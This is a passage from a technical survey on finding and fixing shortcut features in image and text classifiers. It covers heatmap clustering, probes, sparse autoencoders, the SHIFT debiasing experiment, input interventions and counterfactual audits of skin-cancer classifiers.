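The copyright tag was easy to find because it was always in a corner and appeared in many pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions on five image collections, each with a known shortcut. They made two versions of four of the collections, with 1,000 images in each version. In one version, 98% of the images in each category had that category's typical shortcut feature, leaving ten exceptions per category. In the other, only one category was skewed this way, and the shortcut feature was evenly divided in the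 other. They left the fifth collection, images of ovarian follicles, unchanged.

They trained a network on each version and used SpRAy to sort the images by the shortcut feature. The table shows, for each rare group, what share of the images they assigned to it really belonged there.

| Task | Shortcut | Both categories skewed | One category skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
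| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | no usable clusters |
| Blond or not | Gender | no usable clusters | no usable clusters |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | no usable clusters for healthy tissue, 73% for cancer | 82% |
| Growth stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | (one version only) |

Only the squares gave consistently accurate results. The failure with the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a similar mark as their main example. But in the new test, every picture had a watermark, and only its opacity varied.

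Getting even these results took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps and outlined clusters by hand. They tried many settings, and the most important was the network layer from which they computed the heatmaps. They could tell when a setting worked because they knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce their results.

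However, finding a candidate feature is easier than assigning every image to the right group. Some of the clusters that counted as failures may have reflected features that the networks relied on. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures with a black bar across them, and in that sample the bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. Among the blond and non-blond faces, it grouped pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no annotations for checking whether the networks relied on these features.

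Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on the training and validation images, where exceptions were rare by design. An unlabelled pool with more conflict examples might also help, because it would give SpRAy larger groups to find, but it would not make a complex feature such as gender easier to recognise from heatmaps.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

SpRAy's successes don't show whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one category a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which the network could use as a shortcut. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut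 if adding it to images from other categories made the network assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for all three shortcuts.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar. For hand X-rays with a tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the heatmap method. The normal networks still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heatmap can highlight a tag that the network ignores. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut, even when the researchers knew about it.

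Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who has only X-rays without a tag. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on these X-rays, so they were noticeably different. For the fourth method, the similarity was 0.75. But an engineer with a single network has no other heatmaps to compare, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

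In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants, chosen at random, heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: heatmaps, the training images that most influenced an output, or concept scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to a concept the user defined in advance.

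For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without explanations was 4 in both groups. In the uninformed group, each kind of explanation lowered it to 3. In the informed group, concept scores lowered it to 2 and the other two kinds to 3. Explanations made people more doubtful, but only informed participants with concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. Concept scores are also the only kind that requires someone to already suspect the shortcut.

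Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations do contain information about the shortcut, even if people can't see it. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. They used 70 networks of each kind to train another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50%. With heatmaps, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second set, it was just as accurate on explanations of pictures that did not contain the shortcut and came from unrelated categories.

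This is a good answer to the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The second classifier learned from 140 networks, and the researchers already knew which of them had one particular shortcut. An engineer with one trained network and no specific shortcut in mind has no such collection, and even correctly learning that the network uses a shortcut wouldn't tell the engineer which one.

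### Asking a language model for the difference

A language model can suggest features that its user has not thought of. Dunlap and colleagues' system, VisDiff, takes two sets of images and outputs a ranked list of descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. It works in two stages:

- To propose descriptions, VisDiff picks 20 random images from each set and captions them with an image model. GPT-4 reads the captions and suggests differences. VisDiff repeats this with new samples and pools the suggestions.
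- To rank them, VisDiff uses CLIP to measure how well each description matches every image in both sets. A description's score is the probability that a random image from the first set matches it better than a random image from the second. VisDiff discards differences that are not statistically significant.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences, 150 of which were classed as easy, medium or hard. An easy pair might contrast dogs in a park with cats in a park, and a hard pair might contrast people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. GPT-4 marked the descriptions, giving half credit for partial matches. VisDiff's top description scored 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. The best of its top five scored 99%, 86% and 80%. These results date from 2023, and newer models may do better.

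To describe a classifier with VisDiff, one can compare the high-scoring and low-scoring parts of a pool. These parts will rarely differ as cleanly as dogs and cats, so Dunlap and colleagues also tested mixed sets. When they swapped about 30% of the images between the sets of a hard pair, accuracy for the top description fell only from 63% to 49%.

A harder problem arises when two features differ between the sets by nearly the same amount. For the invented tank detector at a mix rate of 5%, the share of bright photographs differs by 85 percentage points between the two sets, and the share with tanks by 78. CLIP may well recognise tanks more reliably than brightness, and "photographs of tanks" would then rank first. The captions can also leave out the feature that matters. They are unlikely to mention faint compression marks, for example, although VisDiff can find some differences in style.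 It reported that a newer image generator produced more vibrant colours than an older one, and measurements of colour saturation confirmed a small difference.

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes Bias-to-Text, a method that compares a classifier's errors with its correct answers within one category. It captions the misclassified images and extracts common keywords, then uses CLIP to score each keyword by how much better it matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. Comparing within a category helps to remove the intended feature from the comparison, because all the images in the water bird category, for example, contain a water bird. However, someone has to label the images, and the set must contain enough exceptions for the classifier to make errors.

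On Waterbirds, the method found keywords such as "forest" and "bamboo" for misclassified water birds, while "bird" and "species" scored close to zero. For a classifier of hair colour, it found the keyword "man" for misclassified blond people. Because the keyword describes people the classifier got wrong, it shows that the classifier associated blond hair with women. Some of the method's suggestions were new to the researchers, such as "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees.

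Kim, Mo and colleagues validate their score by showing that the classifier is less accurate on images that match higher-scoring keywords, with a correlation of −0.95 between score and accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are computed from the same CLIP similarities and the same errors, which almost guarantees a strong correlation. The method also recovered the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and in the hair-colour data, which is better evidence.

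*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding features of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The method first converts each text into a list of numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each list from a small number of active features. It then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts in which a feature is strongly active with texts in which it is inactive, and describes the difference, for instance as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

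On artificial data with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered those answers better than competing methods, by at least 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings, using 10 to 100 times less computing power than recent methods based on language models. To describe a text classifier, one could use its score as the outcome, though the features would come from a separate model of the texts, not from inside the classifier.

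The selection step could also help when the intended feature is already known. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model can perform this step, which makes it easy to account for other variables. A researcher could then look for features that predict the classifier's score among texts in the same intended category.

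### From a description to a test

Even an accurate description of the difference between two groups may name a feature that has little effect on the classifier. Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare images that two networks had both misclassified with images that they had classified correctly. One of the two top descriptions of the errors was "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used an object detector to find images with people and compared the networks' accuracy on images with and without people. One network was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other on 68.8% and 72.3%. Both were less accurate on images with people, as the description suggested, but a difference of about three points explains few of the errors. The difference also comes from comparing different images rather than edited versions of the same image.

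Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence for the copyright tag because they changed the pictures. Removing the tag from horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A useful description is specific enough to suggest a change like this, and language-model agents can now also make such changes to test their own descriptions. Until someone has made the change, the description is only a candidate. Finding no candidate is weak evidence that the classifier uses no shortcut, since most participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not reject a faulty classifier even when they were shown its explanations.

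## Looking inside the network for features it uses and features it leaves unused

If a tank detector's outputs follow brightness, it may be ignoring tanks for either of two reasons. The network may never have learned to detect them, so nothing inside it distinguishes a tank from a bush. Or it may detect them at an intermediate stage but give that information little or no weight in its answer. The two cases can produce identical outputs but need different fixes. If the network already detects tanks, changing its last step may be enough; otherwise, someone has to train the rest of the network further or start from a different one.

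To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers that it computes on the way from the input to the output.

### Probes and concept vectors

The last step of most classifiers is simple. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of activations h(x), and the output layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b.

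A *linear probe* is another formula of the same form, p(x) = v · h(x) + c, trained to predict a feature from the activations while the network stays unchanged. To probe for tanks, a researcher runs the network on pictures annotated for whether they contain a tank, records the activations, and fits v and c by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no data. The probe's accuracy on new pictures shows how well the activations reveal whether a picture contains a tank.

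The pictures have to include conflict examples, or the probe could predict tanks by reading brightness.

A probe can detect information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose h(x) contains only two numbers, one that is high for bright pictures and one that is high for tanks. A probe with v = (0, 1) detects tanks perfectly. But if the output weights are w = (4, 0), moving the activations one unit in the direction v changes the score by w · v = 0, so the classifier doesn't use the second number. The probe's accuracy can't show this because it doesn't depend on w. The pathology network described earlier is a real example. Its activations revealed the hospital, but removing most of that information barely affected its diagnoses.

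A *concept activation vector* goes a step further. The researcher collects inputs that show a concept, such as stripes, and others chosen at random, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept. The researcher then computes how fast the output for a category changes as the activations move along v:

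S(x) = ∇ₕ s(x) · v.

A common summary is the share of a category's inputs for which S(x) is positive. This kind of concept score led the informed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study to reject faulty classifiers. The score measures only the effect of small changes on the output, and the direction of those changes may mix several features. If all the striped examples are outdoor photographs, the vector will partly represent the outdoors. Almost any direction also has some effect, so the researcher should compare the score with scores for vectors from random sets of inputs.

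Probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One safeguard is to measure how much better the same probe does on the trained network than on an untrained copy.

A probe can also fail when the network does encode the feature, either because no linear formula can read the encoding or because the probe had too few examples. In practice, "absent" means that a simple probe trained on a reasonable number of examples could not detect the feature.

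### Ignored features that were still in the network

The best-known evidence that networks often encode features they seem not to use comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They made versions of Waterbirds that varied in how strongly bird and background were correlated, and trained a network on each. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

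| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network's training images included no birds on the wrong background, and the background caused it to misclassify most images in its worst group. But it classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as accurately as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%. Since this test left the output layer unchanged, the network was already using the bird to some extent, but the background was outweighing it.

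These networks had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, which probably helped, because ImageNet shows birds in many settings. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise. The bottom half showed the intended feature, which was harder to recognise: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

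When the two halves were completely correlated in training, the networks used only the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. An empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0, so blacking out the top half was not a fair test of what the networks had learned about the bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression probe on a balanced set of images. The probe identified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, it was accurate for all three and nearly matched networks trained on the bottom half alone.

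The results on cars and trucks show that simplicity bias can keep a network from learning a feature properly, as well as from using it. This seems most likely when the correlation is complete and the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut. In earlier experiments on artificial data, which Kirichenko and colleagues discuss, networks also failed to represent some predictive features.

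### Replacing only the last layer

A probe for the intended feature is a classifier, so it can replace the network's output layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the usual way, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small set in which all combinations of label and shortcut are equally common. To use more of the available data, they train the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

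They tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

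The average fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups by how common they were in the training data, where the shortcut usually helps. The new last layer did slightly better on Waterbirds than a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels (92.9% against 91.4%), but worse on the sentence task (74.7% against 77.7%).

However, the balanced set needs labels for both the category and the shortcut, so anyone with such a set already knows about the shortcut and has labelled conflict examples. The method is therefore less useful for finding an unknown shortcut than for showing that much of the damage can be in the last layer.

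Replacing the last layer also has limits as a remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues started with an ImageNet classifier that tended to follow texture over shape, and trained a new last layer on images with their original textures removed. The share of matches that were to shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. It could improve accuracy for the worst group, but the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to shortcuts.

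The distinction also matters when training new heads on a frozen network to search for other explanations of the labels. A new linear head can find an unused feature only if the network already encodes it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors require someone to name a feature and supply examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that such methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". Sparse autoencoders instead learn a list of candidate features from activations on unlabelled inputs.

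The autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction. The coefficient fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present for the current input, and b is a constant. The error term ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the coefficients, to minimise

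‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction without the error term. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1. A coefficient of 2 then costs 0.2, so it is worth having only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

Each direction, together with its coefficient, is an *autoencoder feature*, a pattern in the network's activations. A person or a language model has to work out which property of the input it corresponds to, if any, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For example, an autoencoder feature might be active on "she", "her" and women's names.

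Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for many parts of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large general collection of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were activations in the list it described, but on average only 3 to 215 features were active at once, depending on the part of the model. The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so it could contain a shortcut that the features miss.

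An autoencoder feature can be active without affecting the answer, as with a successful probe. To measure its effect, Marks and colleagues compare the output before and after setting its coefficient to zero:

effect = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x).

For a classifier, m can be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.41. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from the slope of m with respect to each coefficient. Using only the slope at the coefficient's current value gives estimates that are too low in the earliest layers, so the method instead uses the slopes at ten points between that value and zero.

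### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these tools to repair a classifier under complete correlation. Their procedure, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy on its own labelled set.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
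3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same labelled set with those features still switched off.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The labelled set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The classifier was a linear output layer on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the words in a biography. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

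The first step found 67 autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues interpreted them by looking at passages from the Pile and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They used no labelled conflict examples and no further biographies, labelled or unlabelled.

They compared SHIFT with several alternatives. *Concept bottleneck probing* trains a classifier only on each biography's similarity to 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two other methods used the balanced set's gender labels to choose what to switch off, one choosing 55 autoencoder features and the other 55 neurons. They also trained an "oracle" classifier on the balanced set with the correct profession labels. They later added a control that switched off randomly chosen features, and repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B.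 The table gives the share of outputs that matched profession and the share that matched gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Method | Matches profession (Pythia) | Matches gender (Pythia) | Worst group (Pythia) | Worst group (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
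| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Autoencoder features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Because the four groups were the same size, these figures also imply how often each classifier followed gender on the conflict examples (female professors and male nurses). The original Pythia classifier did so on about 76% of them. SHIFT reduced this to about 16%, and retraining to about 9%, close to the oracle's 6%.

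The retraining result is the most informative about unused features. The new output layer was trained on the same labels as the original, with gender and profession still completely correlated, yet it learned to classify by profession, so the information about profession must already have been in the activations. On Gemma, switching off the features badly hurt the classifier's performance. Retraining restored it without making the classifier rely on gender again.

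Conflict examples may still have played a part indirectly. The Pile, the general text that in effect served as the unlabelled pool, presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors, so training on it would have favoured separate representations of gender and profession in both the language model and the autoencoders. Training the autoencoders only on biographies of male professors and female nurses would have favoured this separation less.

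Concept bottleneck probing deserves more attention than accounts of this experiment usually give it. On Gemma it came within about six points of SHIFT with retraining, and it needed only a list of keywords. It requires someone to describe the intended feature in words, but so does judging which autoencoder features are relevant.

### How much the autoencoders contributed

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to show the value of autoencoders. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues switched off, ten came from the first stage of Pythia, where each activation depends on a single token. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, nearly as good as switching off all 55. Switching off the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

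The post also describes a repair that needs no autoencoder. Pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" are first deleted from the labelled biographies, and a linear classifier is then trained on activations from an early layer of Pythia. This classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. Using the later layer from the original experiment gave only 86.5% accuracy.

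This is a strong objection to using the experiment as evidence that autoencoders are necessary, though the post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Someone has to think of gender before deleting pronouns, whereas SHIFT showed a person 67 candidate features. But a list of the words that best predict the label would probably have suggested gender too. SHIFT should have a greater advantage when the shortcut is not tied to a few words. The post mentions promising results from later evaluations on more complex data, including the SAEBench benchmark, but describes their settings as still fairly artificial.

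The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter (2024)* describes autoencoders specialised to capture rarer concepts. Using them in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 76.0% to 88.5%, and the additional features accounted for some of what had been in the error term. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models (2026)* chooses features by fitting a sparse linear classifier to the autoencoder features and ranking them by its weights. On the same task, this method needed fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time.

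*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared choosing features by their estimated effect on the output with choosing them by their correlation with the shortcut, using a language model with nine billion parameters. Choosing by effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise names, but choosing by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. An estimated effect is therefore a good reason to test a feature, though researchers still need to remove the feature and see what happens.

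### Neurons or autoencoder features

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the biography experiment, Marks and colleagues found essentially none of the neurons interpretable and gave up on a version of SHIFT that used them. Human raters gave the most influential neurons an average interpretability score of 36.0 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most influential autoencoder features.

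Several 2026 works dispute that neurons are so hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the percentage a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one job. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

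If this is right, someone with a trained classifier could inspect its neurons directly instead of training an autoencoder. This would save a lot of compute, and no part of the activations would be left in an error term. Neurons might also help when there are no labels for training a probe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

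For image classifiers, the benefit may depend on the design of the network. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after the network was retrained with later architectural improvements. This is encouraging for new classifiers, but it doesn't make existing ones with the old design easier to interpret.

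The number of features could also be a problem. Marks and colleagues' 67 were few enough for people to read by hand, but other networks may use many more. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A narrow classifier may need far fewer neurons than these language models.

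The newer findings don't directly contradict the failure of neurons in the biography experiment. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, including many outside the MLP layers, while the 2026 findings support MLP neurons specifically. A neuron can also be easy to interpret but hard to remove without side effects. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds only one concept at a time, but switching it off would affect both subjects. A neuron that helped to detect gender in some biographies and profession in others would cause the same problem for SHIFT, even if a person could describe it clearly.

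## Testing a suspected feature by changing the input

Anyone who can run a classifier can change its input, whereas switching off a neuron requires access to the network's activations. They might darken a photograph of a tank, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. This kind of experiment, called an *intervention*, applies the definition of reliance directly.

Changing the input gives stronger evidence than counting how often the outputs agree with a feature, because it can separate features that always appear together in the collected data. If every bright photograph in a pool also shows open sky, someone can paint trees over the sky while keeping the average brightness the same. The edited photographs are conflict examples, bright but without open sky, that the pool did not contain.

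### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the average change in output when only the feature changes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines it as

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ].

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for input x, E is an average over inputs, and C is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. do(C = 1) means setting the feature to present, rather than selecting inputs that already have it.

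For example, suppose a program makes a bright and a dark version of each of four photographs, and a tank detector gives them these invented scores for "tank":

| Photograph | Bright version | Dark version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in a field | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Tank among trees | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Empty meadow | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Empty forest | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The effect of brightness is the mean of the last column, 0.75. If painting over the sky in the field and the meadow lowers their scores by only 0.02 on average, the detector relies on brightness and hardly on sky. This test needs no labels, and nobody has to annotate the original photographs for brightness, because the program sets the brightness of both versions.

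An average can hide effects that cancel out. If brightening raised the score by 0.6 for photographs of forests and lowered it by 0.6 for photographs of deserts, the average effect over equal numbers of each would be zero. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies the measure to text, also defines the effect for a single input. Listing these individual effects would reveal the cancellation.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) compares this measure with scores based on concept vectors, which it says capture only an association between the concept and the output. If a vector for stripes partly represents the outdoors, adding stripes to a photograph without changing its background tests the effect of stripes separately from that of the outdoors.

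### Removing a feature

The simplest intervention is to remove or suppress the suspected feature. For instance, researchers have tested ImageNet networks on photographs whose pieces were shuffled to suppress the overall shape. In text, the feature may be a single word.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the procedure for text classifiers. Its main test is on networks that take two sentences and classify the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but this alone doesn't show that a network uses the word.

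UNMASK gives a language model training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns, each written as a short test that a program can run. It keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label, then narrows these to the ones for which the classifier predicts that label unusually often even when it is wrong. Both filters need labels. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes it from an example while preserving the relationship between the sentences. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

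The effect is the average change in the probability of the associated label, and measuring it requires only the classifier's outputs. Ravuru and Srivastava say a classifier uses a pattern as a shortcut if removing the pattern lowers that probability by more than a small threshold and the change is statistically significant. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a related network with the same training data, relied on only six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of about 10 but affected neither network.

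The method found no shortcuts in two classifiers of positive and negative reviews, although Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 words or patterns strongly associated with the labels. They had expected this, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the labels record. But if each edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, it can only replace one positive expression with another. The result shows that the classifiers did not depend on those particular expressions, but they may still have relied on positive words in general.

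### Editing with an image generator

Programs can reliably change a photograph's brightness, but removing a tank and filling in the forest behind it is harder. Text-guided image editors can now attempt this from an instruction such as "replace the tank with bushes".

These editors are especially useful when a feature and a label always occur together. *BiasEdit* (2026) describes a system that detects features associated with the labels and edits images to make realistic examples that break the association. Retraining on the edited images improved classifiers even when every original training image followed the shortcut. The same images could be used to test an existing classifier by running it on each original and its edited version, then averaging the differences in its outputs.

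### Finding a change that flips the decision

Unlike the methods so far, a *counterfactual explainer* doesn't need a suspected feature to start with. It looks for a small, realistic change to an input that flips the classifier's decision. A person then compares the two versions and identifies the difference. If the explainer changes the decision from "tank" to "no tank" by darkening the sky and leaving the tank untouched, the person has a candidate feature and evidence that the classifier responds to it.

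The change has to be one that people can see. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, in which alterations too faint to notice flip the prediction, and a person couldn't learn from them whether the classifier relies on brightness or tanks. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) measures how often a change that flips the classifier's prediction also flips a second classifier's, since an adversarial alteration is less likely to flip both. But an edit that exposes a shortcut perfectly could fail this check if the second classifier doesn't share the shortcut.

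A single flip also shows only one way to change the decision. *SCE-LITE-HQ* therefore generates two counterfactuals for each image and measures how different they are. If the classifier uses several features, each counterfactual may reveal a different one.

### The audit of skin-lesion classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactuals to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps for the public. The others were academic models or reproductions of them, including DeepDerm and a smaller version of a competition winner called SIIM-ISIC.

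DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. For each classifier and each collection, they trained a separate generator G. It takes an image x and a target c from 0 to 9, which stands for one of ten equal ranges of the classifier's output f. Training rewards the generator for meeting three conditions:

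- The new image looks real to a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.
- The classifier's output is close to the target, so f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05. With c = 9, for example, the output should be about 0.95.
- The generator can undo its own change. If f(x) was in range c, then G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x for any other target c′.

An earlier version of this technique compared generated images with real images that the classifier had given the target output. If images classified as malignant often contained a ruler, the generator might have learned to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing generated images with all real images. To make the differences visible to people, they also reduced the weight on the third condition from 100 to 3, so the changes were not the smallest that could flip the classifier.

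For each image, the generator made two versions, one meant to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, helps to cancel out any distortion that the generator adds to every image. DeGrave and colleagues discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. This left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, each with a pair for every classifier.

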